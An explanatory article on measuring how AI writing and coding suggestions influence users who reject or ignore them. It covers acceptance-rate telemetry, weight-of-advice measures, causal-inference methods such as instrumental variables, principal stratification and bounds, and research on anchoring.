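# Measuring how AI outputs influence people who reject or ignore them

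## What acceptance measures record and what they leave out

Many AI systems make suggestions that people can decline. An email program suggests the rest of a sentence, a code editor suggests the next few lines, and a forecasting tool suggests a number. Companies and researchers usually measure such a system's influence by how often people accept its suggestions. This measure leaves out any effect the suggestions have on people who decline them.

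Suppose a writer who supports keeping the death penalty legal is writing a short essay on whether it should be illegal. She types "In my view" and pauses, and her writing assistant finishes the sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids cruel and unusual punishment. She deletes the suggestion and spends the next paragraph explaining why the Eighth Amendment argument fails. The suggestion comes from an experiment described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even participants who accepted nothing moved towards the AI's side. A count of accepted text would show no contribution from the assistant to her essay, although she had not planned to write about the Constitution and may finish more or less sure of her view.

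Exposure means showing a person an AI output, whether or not they asked for it or use it. Uptake means the recorded use of that output, such as accepting the text, switching to the advised answer or clicking. In some products, most exposures end without uptake. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) studied GitHub Copilot, which displays proposed code inside a programmer's editor, and found that users accepted 27% of the completions they saw. This acceptance rate would not capture any effect that merely seeing an output has on a person's beliefs or judgments.

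### What a log can hold

A person can accept a suggestion, edit it, reject it or ignore it, and software can log all four, though imperfectly. Microsoft's programming interface for suggestions in its VS Code editor has three possible outcomes (accepted, rejected, ignored) and a separate signal for partial acceptance. The coding telemetry of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the labels ACCEPT, REJECT, DISCARD and EMPTY. Editing takes longer to detect because the software has to compare the accepted text with what remains of it later. When Ziegler and colleagues made this comparison, an average of 64% of a user's accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes.

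People reject an output when they see it and decline it, and ignore it when they pass over it without making a decision. Both can involve the same typing, and vendors distinguish them by convention. Microsoft labels an unaccepted suggestion "rejected" only if the user takes an explicit action to reject it, and otherwise "ignored", with a flag for whether the user's typing departed from the suggestion. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined the 2022 version of Copilot, which counted typing on as a rejection. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions describes both conventions in one product. A programmer who keeps typing is counted as ignoring the suggested code, but someone who keeps typing in a pull request description (the note that explains a proposed change to a codebase) is counted as rejecting the suggested prose. Rejection counts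 from such logs can therefore include people who never looked at the suggestion as well as people who read it and declined it.

Copilot's telemetry records when a suggestion appears and whether the user accepts, browses or rejects it, but not what the user does in between. To estimate how much reading goes on behind a rejection, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers complete a coding task, then watch a recording of their session and label what they had been doing between those events. The programmers accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions. They spent 22.4% of the average session thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code. When a programmer was verifying a suggestion, the chance of acceptance was 0.70, so roughly three in ten of the suggestions they examined this way were not accepted. The sample was small and came from one organisation,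 and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before, but the results suggest that programmers take in at least some of the suggestions they decline.

A logged acceptance also does not always mean that the programmer approved of the code. Some programmers accepted code before judging it, to see it with colour highlighting or to find out where a series of one-line suggestions was heading.

Acceptance logs don't record a person's beliefs, her confidence in them, her choice of topic or her willingness to say "I don't know". Researchers have to ask her about those or study what she does next. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about the effects of social media with an assistant that favoured one side. The platform logged whether participants accepted, edited or ignored each suggestion. In the interviews, with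 a replay of the session on screen, one participant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote about the same topic from the opposite side. A third judged influence by acceptance and denied that there had been any: "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

Willingness to say "I don't know" is the easiest of these to overlook. The death-penalty experiment used a five-point scale on which 3 meant "not sure". A person who moves from 3 to 4 has shifted by one point and has also stopped reporting that she is undecided.

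### The usual measures

Writing and coding tools mostly yield the first two measures below, and experiments on advice yield the others.

| Measure | Formula | Contribution of a person who declines |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions displayed | Adds to the denominator only |
| Share of text from the AI | words accepted from the AI ÷ words in the final text | Zero |
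| Agreement rate | final answers matching the AI's ÷ all final answers | Zero |
| Switch rate | first answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | Zero |
| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Zero if the estimate stays put |

Share of text measures how much of a finished essay came from the assistant. In 1,291 earlier writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues reanalysed, it averaged about 31% for people with an assistant. They also used regression to test whether people who saw more suggestions about a topic wrote more words about it. Each suggestion seen was associated with 4.43 more words on the topic in the finished essay, or 1.95 more when they counted only words the writer had typed. Share of text doesn't capture this second association. It is a correlation, and part of it probably reflects the writer's influence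 on the suggestions, since the assistant based them on what the writer had already typed.

Agreement and switching are easy to confuse. Suppose people answer 100 questions and match the AI on 60 before seeing its answer. They then change to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 40 and keep the rest of their answers. The agreement rate is 70%, and the switch rate is 25% of the 40 initial disagreements. The AI did not cause most of the agreement, which is why *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. Definitions of switching vary. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as a proportion of cases, which, read literally, would give 10% in this example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found each rate in eight of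 them.

Weight of advice comes from research on human advisers that uses the judge-advisor framework, in which one person, the judge, receives a recommendation from another and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the AI versions of these measures to that work. The formula gives how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If she first estimates 100, sees advice of 160 and ends at 130, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. If she ends at 110, it is about 0.17. Weight of advice is the most sensitive of the five measures because it can register a small shift like this in someone who would say she had rejected the advice.

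If she ends at 100, the weight is 0/60, or zero. She may have started out fairly sure that the true figure was between 90 and 110 and now think it could be anywhere from 80 to 150. Or she may have found the advice so poor that she trusts her own figure more than before. The weight is zero in both cases because the formula does not include confidence.

Common ways of cleaning the data discard more information. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after excluding cases where the advice and first estimate were less than five units apart and setting ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Excluding small gaps is reasonable because dividing by a tiny gap can produce an enormous ratio. But setting negative ratios to 0 means that a person who reacts against advice of 160 by lowering their estimate from 100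 to 90 scores 0 instead of −0.17, the same as someone who did not react.

These measures all require a first estimate. If the advice is on the screen before the person has answered, the formula lacks a term in both its numerator and its denominator and cannot be applied. The switch rate cannot be calculated either, for the same reason. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction from before the AI's recommendation. Experimenters can collect that prediction, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis, but autocomplete shows a suggestion while the writer is still composing her sentence. When first answers are missing, researchers can instead use answers from a group that never sees the AI, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does to infer acceptance for some of its data. It then sets the acceptance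 rate to zero wherever people moved away from the AI's recommendation, because it treats that movement as rejection.

That is a reasonable way to score acceptance, but zero acceptance does not establish zero influence. Some of the field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two. Raees and Papangelis describe "relative self-reliance" as the case in which a person rejects wrong advice and decides correctly without being influenced by it. The data behind such a score show only a correct first answer, wrong advice and a correct final answer, so the absence of influence is an inference.

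### Why developers count acceptances

Acceptance is easy to measure. The software has to register the keystroke that accepts a suggestion in order to insert the text, so it can collect data from every user without a survey. Acceptance is also related to how productive users feel. Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to their usage data and found that acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than any other measurement they tested, including several measures of whether accepted code survived. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation between users. They recommended the rate for coarse monitoring but warned against optimising it blindly, because a tool's developer could raise it by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn.

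According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of characters that users accept and keep. This target is harder to game, but it still measures uptake.

These numbers remain in everyday use. GitHub tests candidate models on segments of its users and compares acceptance rate, how often suggestions appear, edit quality and retention. Customers also see the figures, on dashboards that GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announced in February. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* recommends that managers look at trends in the acceptance rate to judge whether developers trust Copilot's output. The counting rules are somewhat arbitrary, since GitHub counts a click on the Copy button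 as an acceptance but not the same copy made with Ctrl+C.

Cursor, an AI code editor, also uses acceptance to train the model that makes its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when that chance is below 25%. The trained model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate, so programmers see fewer suggestions that they then reject. But the simplified reward is the same for every rejected suggestion, whether the programmer never looked at it or dropped her own plan after reading it.

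There is a strong case for measuring acceptance, and a developer who could take only one measurement would do well to choose it. Acceptance is often the largest and most consequential channel of influence. Accepted code gets run and accepted sentences reach readers, while a rejected line of code cannot itself introduce a bug. Even in the essays about social media, where ideas mattered more than wording, more than half of the extra words associated with a suggestion were words the writer had accepted.

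Suggestions that people don't accept could still account for much of the total influence. At Copilot's acceptance rate of 27%, 73 of every 100 suggestions are not accepted. If those had, on average, 37% of the effect of accepted ones, the two groups would have the same total effect. The true figure is probably far lower for code, because programmers never read many of the suggestions, but that is much less obvious for suggestions in an essay on the death penalty.

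### Which way the influence runs

People who reject an AI output can still move towards its position, as when a writer deletes a suggested sentence and later grants its point in her own words. They can also move away from it. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' interviews said that a suggestion they disagreed with "made me want to push back at it". Others may keep their answer but become more or less confident in it, which is why *More Isn't Always Better* records changes in confidence separately from agreement and switching. If some people move towards an output and others move away, the average change can be near zero even though almost everyone was affected.

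The influence can also help people. Ziegler and colleagues' productivity survey included the statement "I learn from the suggestions GitHub Copilot shows me", and a developer can learn from a suggestion without accepting it. The researchers argue that a useful template to tinker with may be worth as much as a correct but obvious line of code. They cite earlier research on translating code between programming languages, in which developers sometimes valued suggestions that were wrong.

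## How to define and estimate the effect on people who decline

A developer may learn something from an AI suggestion she rejects, and a writer may become more committed to his original view after rejecting one. To measure either effect, a researcher needs to know what the person would have thought without the suggestion. Nobody can observe that for a single person, but an experiment can estimate the average over many people. Estimating it for people who decline is harder, because researchers can identify them only after they have seen the output.

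### Potential outcomes

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the side the AI outputs support. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the answer she gives if the software shows her AI outputs, and Y(0), the answer she gives if it doesn't. Her exposure effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose the writer who deleted the suggestion about the Eighth Amendment answers 2 afterwards. The researcher sees that answer but not the one she would have given without the suggestion. If she would have answered 1, the suggestion moved her up a point even though she rejected it. If she would have answered 2 anyway, it had no effect on her answer.

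Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, contrasts two traditions of thinking about such comparisons. Statisticians started from farm experiments, in which the researcher randomly assigned fertilisers to plots of land. Economists started from people who choose their own treatment and who differ, even before treatment, from those who choose otherwise. AI suggestions involve both situations, because a developer can randomly assign who sees them, but each user chooses whether to accept them.

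### The intention-to-treat effect

If a coin toss decides who sees the outputs, the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before, including the answers they would give without AI. The control group's mean therefore estimates the average of Y(0) for everybody in the experiment, and the exposed group's mean estimates the average of Y(1) for everybody. The difference between the means is the intention-to-treat effect:

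ITT = mean answer of everyone assigned to see outputs − mean answer of everyone assigned not to

This formula doesn't use acceptance data. People stay in their randomly assigned group whether they accept, reject or ignore the outputs. In an invented example with samples large enough to ignore chance, the control group averages 3.00, the exposed group averages 3.40, and 70% of the exposed group accept at least one suggestion. The intention-to-treat effect is 3.40 − 3.00 = 0.40.

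In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) recommend this estimate as the simplest way to handle people who don't take up a treatment, but warn that it may not answer the researcher's original question. It often does answer the question for a developer deciding whether to release a feature, because she controls what the software displays but not whether people accept it.

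A researcher can compute the same difference for any outcome. When shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the mean, an effect may still show up in the spread of answers, the share answering "not sure" or average confidence. Comparing these between the two groups doesn't require acceptance data either.

The estimate depends on the control group staying unexposed and on one person's exposure not affecting another's answers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to AI changes human performance. They report that AI tools are now so common in everyday work that keeping a control group free of them is hard, and that a model may change during a study. If control participants use a chatbot themselves, the experiment measures the effect of extra AI output on people who already see a lot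 of it.

### The estimate for adopters and the exclusion restriction

Researchers often want to know what a treatment does to the people who take it. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) sets out the conditions under which an experiment can estimate this when some people don't follow their assignment. It uses the random assignment as an "instrument", meaning something that changes whether people take the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way.

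In general they need four types of person: those who take the treatment only if assigned to it (compliers), those who always take it, those who never do, and those who do the opposite of what they're told. If the control group has no access to the AI, nobody there can accept anything, and only two types remain. Some people would accept a suggestion if they saw one, and the rest would decline. The intention-to-treat effect is an average over the two, weighted by their shares:

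0.40 = 0.70 × (effect on accepters) + 0.30 × (effect on rejecters)

This is one equation with two unknowns. The instrumental-variable estimate solves it by setting the effect on rejecters to zero. The effect on accepters is then the intention-to-treat effect divided by the uptake rate, which is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57. This step relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that being shown an output has no effect on people who do not adopt it.

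But the same data fit other solutions equally well. If rejecters moved by 0.30, they contribute 0.09 to the total, which leaves 0.31 for the accepters, or about 0.44 each. In that case, a researcher who reports 0.57 has credited the accepters with the rejecters' share. More importantly, she can't cite her analysis as evidence that rejecters were unaffected, because she assumed they were.

Random assignment does not make the exclusion restriction true. Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial of the method's assumptions, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) advises arguing for it case by case. One of Imbens's examples is the Vietnam War lottery that set men's priority for the US draft, which economists have used to estimate the effect of military service on later earnings. Under this restriction, a man with a high draft priority who never served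 counts as unaffected by the lottery. That is reasonable if he was medically unfit. But if he stayed at university for two more years to avoid the draft, or left the country, the lottery changed his career even though he declined the "treatment". Similarly, a writer who reads a suggestion, rejects it and spends a paragraph rebutting it has still been affected by it.

Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, show with real data how much the assumption can matter. The original experiment sent randomly selected doctors reminders about which patients were eligible for a flu vaccine. Among the 2,893 patients, 31% of those whose doctor received a reminder got the vaccine, compared with 19% of the others. Flu-related hospitalisation rates were 7.8% in the reminder group and 9.2% in the other group. If the reminders affected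 hospitalisation only through the vaccine, the vaccine cut hospitalisation by about 8 percentage points among patients whose vaccination depended on the reminder.

Hirano and colleagues doubted that the reminder affected patients' health only by changing whether they got vaccinated. It might also lead a doctor to vaccinate earlier or to advise patients on avoiding infection, which could help people who were going to get the vaccine anyway. When they allowed for this, they estimated that the reminder's benefit was about 4 points for patients whose vaccination depended on it and about 5 points for those who would have been vaccinated anyway. Both estimates are uncertain, but much of the vaccine's apparent effect could have come from the reminder itself.

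They were willing to keep the restriction for patients who would never have had the vaccine, because a doctor who saw no need to vaccinate them probably took no other action either. Those patients correspond to people who reject an AI suggestion, but the argument doesn't carry over because the patients never saw the letter, while people who reject a suggestion have usually seen it and may have thought about it for some time.

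The data can sometimes show that the exclusion restriction is false. On a scale from 1 to 5, nobody can move more than 4 points, so if only accepters move, the intention-to-treat effect can't exceed four times the uptake rate. With 5% uptake, the maximum is 0.20 points, and a measured effect of 0.40 would mean that some people who accepted nothing had moved.

A finer check compares answers one at a time. Suppose 12% of the exposed group both declined every suggestion and answered 4. If exposure hadn't changed their answers, about 12% of the control group should be people who would also have declined every suggestion and who answered 4. If only 8% of the control group answered 4, exposure must have changed some rejecters' answers. Imbens applies a check of this type to the flu data and finds a slight violation that is not statistically significant. Passing such checks is only weak evidence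 that exposure doesn't affect rejecters. At 70% uptake the ceiling is 2.80, so the first check could not detect a shift of 0.30 in rejecters' answers.

A person who accepts one suggestion and declines nine counts among the 70% who accepted something, but the nine she declined may have influenced her too. Hirano and colleagues point out that attributing the effect on compliers to the treatment itself requires another assumption, even when the exclusion restriction holds for everyone else. So the figure of 0.57, or 0.44, is the effect of the whole session on people who accepted something, not the effect of accepting.

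### Why comparing rejecters with the control group misleads

An analyst with an acceptance log might more directly compare the exposed people who accepted nothing with the control group. If the non-accepters average 2.90 and the control group averages 3.00, the AI appears either not to have moved them toward its output or to have moved them slightly away from it.

That comparison is between a selected group and an unselected one. People who decline every suggestion probably already disagreed with the AI more than average. The control group includes people like them, but also the 70% who would have accepted at least one suggestion, and they raise its mean. If the people who decline would have averaged 2.60 without exposure, exposure raised their average by 0.30, and the apparent decrease of 0.10 comes entirely from the choice of comparison.

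Comparing accepters with the whole control group overstates the AI's effect on them. Accepters must average about 3.61 for the exposed group to average 3.40, which puts them 0.61 above the control mean. In the case where rejecters moved by 0.30, accepters would have averaged about 3.17 without AI, so the true effect on them is only 0.44.

Each row below is consistent with all the data from the experiment: the two group means, the 70% uptake, and the averages of 3.61 for exposed accepters and 2.90 for exposed rejecters.

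| Rejecters' average if unexposed | Effect on rejecters | Accepters' average if unexposed | Effect on accepters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | +0.40 | 3.21 | +0.40 |
| 2.60 | +0.30 | 3.17 | +0.44 |
| 2.90 | 0 | 3.04 | +0.57 |
| 3.20 | −0.30 | 2.91 | +0.70 |

The error is post-treatment selection, the bias that arises from grouping people by something the exposure influenced. Montgomery and colleagues demonstrate it with their own experiment. Participants read a short biography of a state supreme court judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. That added sentence lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. After the biography, the researchers also asked participants how close they felt to the judge ideologically. When the researchers split participants by their answers, the added sentence appeared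 to raise support by 0.26 among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

The split had undone the randomisation. The endorsement made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it (4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Declining a suggestion sorts people in a similar way. Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can be any size and go in either direction, and that a bigger sample doesn't remove it. The mistake is also common. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, 35 selected on, or controlled for, something measured after the treatment.

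A related problem arises when an outcome exists only for some people. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing the friendliness of the replies therefore means comparing two different sets of officials. The same problem affects studies of how forcefully writers argue against suggestions they rejected, because the control group rejected nothing.

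### Principal stratification

A better way to define the group is by what people would do, whether or not they get the chance. Frangakis and Rubin proposed this in 2002 under the name principal stratification, and *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) summarises the idea. A principal stratum is a set of people who would respond in the same way under each assignment. Here one stratum consists of everyone who would decline if shown the outputs. Because the definition covers both assignments, the coin toss can't change who belongs to it, and a comparison of Y(1) with Y(0) inside the stratum is a genuine causal effect:

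effect on rejecters = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people who would decline if shown the outputs

The definition is sound, but we can identify only half of the people it covers. In the exposed group, we can see who rejects the output, and their average is 2.90. In the control group, the people who would have rejected it are mixed in with everyone else, so we don't know the rejecters' average without exposure. The effect is 2.90 minus that unknown average, and every method of estimating the effect is a way of estimating that average.

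The exclusion restriction sets the rejecters' average answer when unexposed at 2.90. An alternative, principal ignorability, which *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023) examines, does not assume that the effect is zero. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who would decline and those who would accept have the same average answer when unexposed. If the researcher has recorded no characteristics, her estimate of the rejecters' unexposed average is the control mean of 3.00, which reproduces the misleading −0.10. If she recorded everyone's opinion beforehand, she can give more weight to control participants whose earlier opinions resemble the rejecters', and her estimate may be much closer to 2.60. The assumption still fails if something she did not record, such as knowledge of the subject, affects both the opinion and the decision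 to decline. A sensitivity analysis shows how far the estimate would shift for failures of different sizes.

Sawada (2019), in *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions*, also starts from a baseline survey. He assumes that ranking people by the baseline variable gives much the same order as ranking them by the answers they would give without exposure. Rejecters' baseline ranks then indicate where they would have ended up without exposure. This could fail if the experiment changes the order even in the control group, for example because writing an essay changes some people's minds and not others'.

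Researchers can also assume a statistical distribution for each type's answers and fit a model that separates the types. Hirano and colleagues did this for the flu data. Without any exclusion restrictions, the standard deviation for the effect on patients whose vaccination depended on the reminder roughly doubled, to 16 percentage points, while the standard deviation for the intention-to-treat effect stayed at 0.8 points.

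### Bounds

A researcher who doesn't want to fill in the missing number, the rejecters' average without exposure, can work out its possible range instead. If random assignment is the only assumption, that average could be anywhere from 1 to 5, so the effect on rejecters lies between −2.10 and +1.90.

The control group's answers narrow the range of possible effects. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) derives bounds on the effect for people who never take the treatment, assuming that treatment is randomly assigned and that assignment never makes anyone less likely to take it. The second assumption holds automatically when the control group has nothing to accept. In the worked example, 30% of the control group would have declined, and they could have given anything from the lowest 30% of the group's answers to the highest 30%. If 10% of the control group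 answered 1, 25% answered 2, 30% answered 3, 25% answered 4 and 10% answered 5, the lowest 30% average 1.67 and the highest 30% average 4.33, so the effect on rejecters lies between −1.43 and +1.23.

That range is still too wide to be very useful, and it includes zero. However, the bounds tighten quickly as acceptance becomes rarer. If 95% of people decline, they make up nearly all of the control group, and their unexposed average must lie between 2.89 and 3.11. The range for the effect is then about 0.21 wide, down from 2.67. The bounds are therefore most informative for products whose users rarely accept anything, where counting acceptances also leaves out the most people.

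Stronger assumptions narrow the range further. If exposure moved nobody away from the AI's side, the effect on rejecters can't be negative. If accepters also moved at least as far on average as rejecters, the effect can't exceed 0.40. The second assumption seems reasonable in many settings. The first is doubtful, because one participant told Bhat and colleagues that a suggestion made them want to push back.

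Economists have also used bounds of this kind to study the draft lottery. *Conscription and Military Service* (2020) examines whether military service led to later imprisonment, while allowing for the possibility that the draft itself affected men who never served.

### Designs that avoid the problem

The assumptions above are meant to correct for self-selection after people have chosen whether to accept or decline the AI output. Researchers still planning an experiment can design it so that self-selection matters less. Several experiments in later sections do this, usually by combining two or more of the designs below.

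In a display-only design, the software shows one group the AI's text or answer with no way to insert it, and shows a control group nothing. None of the difference between the groups can then come from accepted text, so the difference should be zero if the exclusion restriction holds. The comparison identifies the average effect of seeing the output on everyone, including people who would have accepted it given the chance, which is slightly different from the effect on rejecters. People may also read a suggestion less carefully when they can't use it, and they never get to decline it, which might itself harden an opinion.

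Adding a third group with the ordinary accept button lets the researcher separate the effect of seeing the outputs from the effect of being able to accept them. Suppose the control group averages 3.00, the display-only group 3.25 and the group with the button 3.40. Seeing the outputs then raises the average by 0.25, and the option to accept them raises it by another 0.15. Both effects are averages over all participants, so the researcher doesn't need to know who would have declined. The 0.25 rightly includes any effect from display-only participants who come to agree with the AI and type out its view themselves.

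Researchers can randomly assign one group to see outputs that favour one side of a question and another group to see outputs that favour the other. Both groups have an assistant and are interrupted and reminded of the topic, so the difference between their means identifies the effect of the outputs' lean. This design also guards against bias from participants who guess that the study is about AI and adjust their answers, provided they do so equally in both groups.

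The weakness of comparing the two leans is that any effect they share cancels out. Suppose the group with outputs in favour averages 3.50 and the group with outputs against averages 3.30. The gap of 0.20 suggests a modest pull, perhaps 0.10 in each direction. But if people who saw no AI output average 3.00, both groups moved up, by 0.50 and 0.30, and the outputs against the proposal failed to move people against it. This could happen if just thinking about the topic makes people warmer to it, or if the arguments against were so weak that they backfired. Confidence is especially likely to shift the same way in both groups. If both leans make people 10 points more certain of their views, the difference between the groups is zero. Researchers can measure the shared shift by adding a control group that sees no AI output.

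Comparing rejecters across two groups is unsafe even when the groups see outputs that lean in opposite directions. Suppose the outputs influence nobody. Opponents of a proposal, who all answer 2, decline suggestions in its favour, and supporters, who all answer 4, decline suggestions against it. Rejecters then average 2 in one group and 4 in the other, which looks like a large backlash. This can happen even if both groups have the same rejection rate, because the rejecters in each group are different kinds of people.

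A **neutral placebo output** has the same length, format and timing as the real one but takes no side. Comparing the real output with the placebo identifies the effect of taking a side, and comparing the placebo with no output identifies the effect of having an assistant that interrupts and makes suggestions. Neutral placebos are hard to write. A balanced paragraph on the death penalty may introduce the reader to an argument she had not seen, and an irrelevant one about gardening would make her notice that something was odd.

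A placebo can also help researchers exclude people who never looked at the output, if the output sits behind a button that looks the same in every group. The content can't affect whether a person presses the button because she hasn't read it yet, so researchers can limit the comparison to people who pressed it without selecting on a consequence of the content. They can't use acceptance in the same way because people decide whether to accept after reading.

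**Baseline measurement.** Researchers who ask for people's opinions before randomly assigning exposure can form groups that exposure can't have influenced, such as people who already disagreed with the AI's side. The difference between the exposed and unexposed members of that group is an intention-to-treat effect. The group isn't identical to the people who decline, but if 95% of its exposed members decline everything, the two nearly coincide and the bounds described above will be narrow. This is probably the closest an experiment can get to the effect on people who decline without relying on an assumption that the experiment can't test.

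A study with a baseline still needs a control group. If rejecters go from 2.60 before the session to 2.90 after it, the change of 0.30 equals the exposure effect only if similar people would have stayed at 2.60 without the AI. If unexposed people with the same starting opinions rise to 2.70 while writing an essay, the effect is 0.20.

Asking a question before the treatment can also change how people respond to it, and some studies have found priming effects that last for weeks. Blackwell and colleagues describe a trade-off between this risk and the post-treatment selection that can result from asking afterwards. Someone who has just written down a first answer may also be keener to defend it. Montgomery and colleagues suggest collecting the baseline in an earlier wave of the study where possible. A researcher can also ask only a random half of participants for a baseline and check whether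 the exposure effect differs between the halves.

**Later unaided judgments** are answers that everyone gives some time after the software removes the output, with no AI on display. The difference between the randomly assigned groups identifies influence that lasts beyond the display. This helps separate a changed belief from an answer that echoed words on the screen, although a difference that fades could have been a real change of mind that wore off. The delay doesn't reveal who would have declined, so this design works best alongside a baseline or a display-only group. In a variant, people answer a new question that the AI never answered, which tests whether they carry over a line of thought.

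Some people drop out before a later measurement, and if the exposure affects who returns, the dropout reintroduces post-treatment selection. Participants whom the suggestions annoyed might be the least willing to answer another survey and might also have moved furthest from the AI's side. Comparing only those who return would then overstate how far the AI moved people toward its side. Montgomery and colleagues list some remedies, including tracking down a sample of the people who left, or calculating the result twice with the most extreme answers those people could have given.

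## Psychological experiments on information people reject or try to disregard

Users of an AI system choose which outputs to reject, which makes it hard to compare people who reject an output with people who never saw it. Psychologists have often avoided this problem by giving every participant the same reason to reject the same information, such as telling them that a number is random, that an adviser's estimate is useless or that a jury may not consider a confession. They compare these participants' answers with those of people who saw different information or none. Participants don't choose their group, so the difference between the groups is a causal effect. But they disregard the information because someone told them to, and people who weigh a suggestion and decide against it may respond differently.

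### Anchoring on numbers that people know are wrong

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune being spun. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the wheel's number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel produced 10, and 45% in the group whose wheel produced 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

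The wheel's two numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of the gap between the numbers carried over into the answers. Most participants had in effect rejected the wheel's number, since anyone who said the true figure was higher than 10 was also saying it wasn't 10. The result doesn't show how far each group moved, because Tversky and Kahneman gave no estimate from people who saw no number.

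Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original experiment had. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remains large after a correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Its size varies a great deal between studies, though, and chance accounts for only about 6% of that variation. Anchors seem to have less effect on prices. *Anchoring in economics* combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies.

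Anchors influence people's estimates even when they are absurd enough to reject without much thought. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler asked 67 students questions such as whether Gandhi lived to be older or younger than 140, or older or younger than 9. The students' own estimates differed by 0.42 standard deviations between high and low anchors of this kind, compared with 0.17 for plausible anchors such as 79 and 64, though the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant.

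Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered one of 12 months. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, experienced legal professionals' sentencing decisions shifted towards a sentence they had produced themselves by throwing dice.

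One of the legal experiments comes close to a recorded rejection. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes how researchers asked judges how much compensation they would award for a serious injury. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because the damages were below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the others. A judge who denied the motion had formally rejected the claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, yet hearing that claim lowered the average award by 29%. This figure includes all the judges who ruled on the motion, whether they granted or denied it, so it is free of post-treatment selection.

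### Does the belief change, or only the number?

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and the explanation affects how to interpret a shifted estimate. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more reasonable value and stop too early. To illustrate it, they gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested for the predicted movement in one direction away from an anchor in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They found no evidence of it and proposed discarding the model in its current form.

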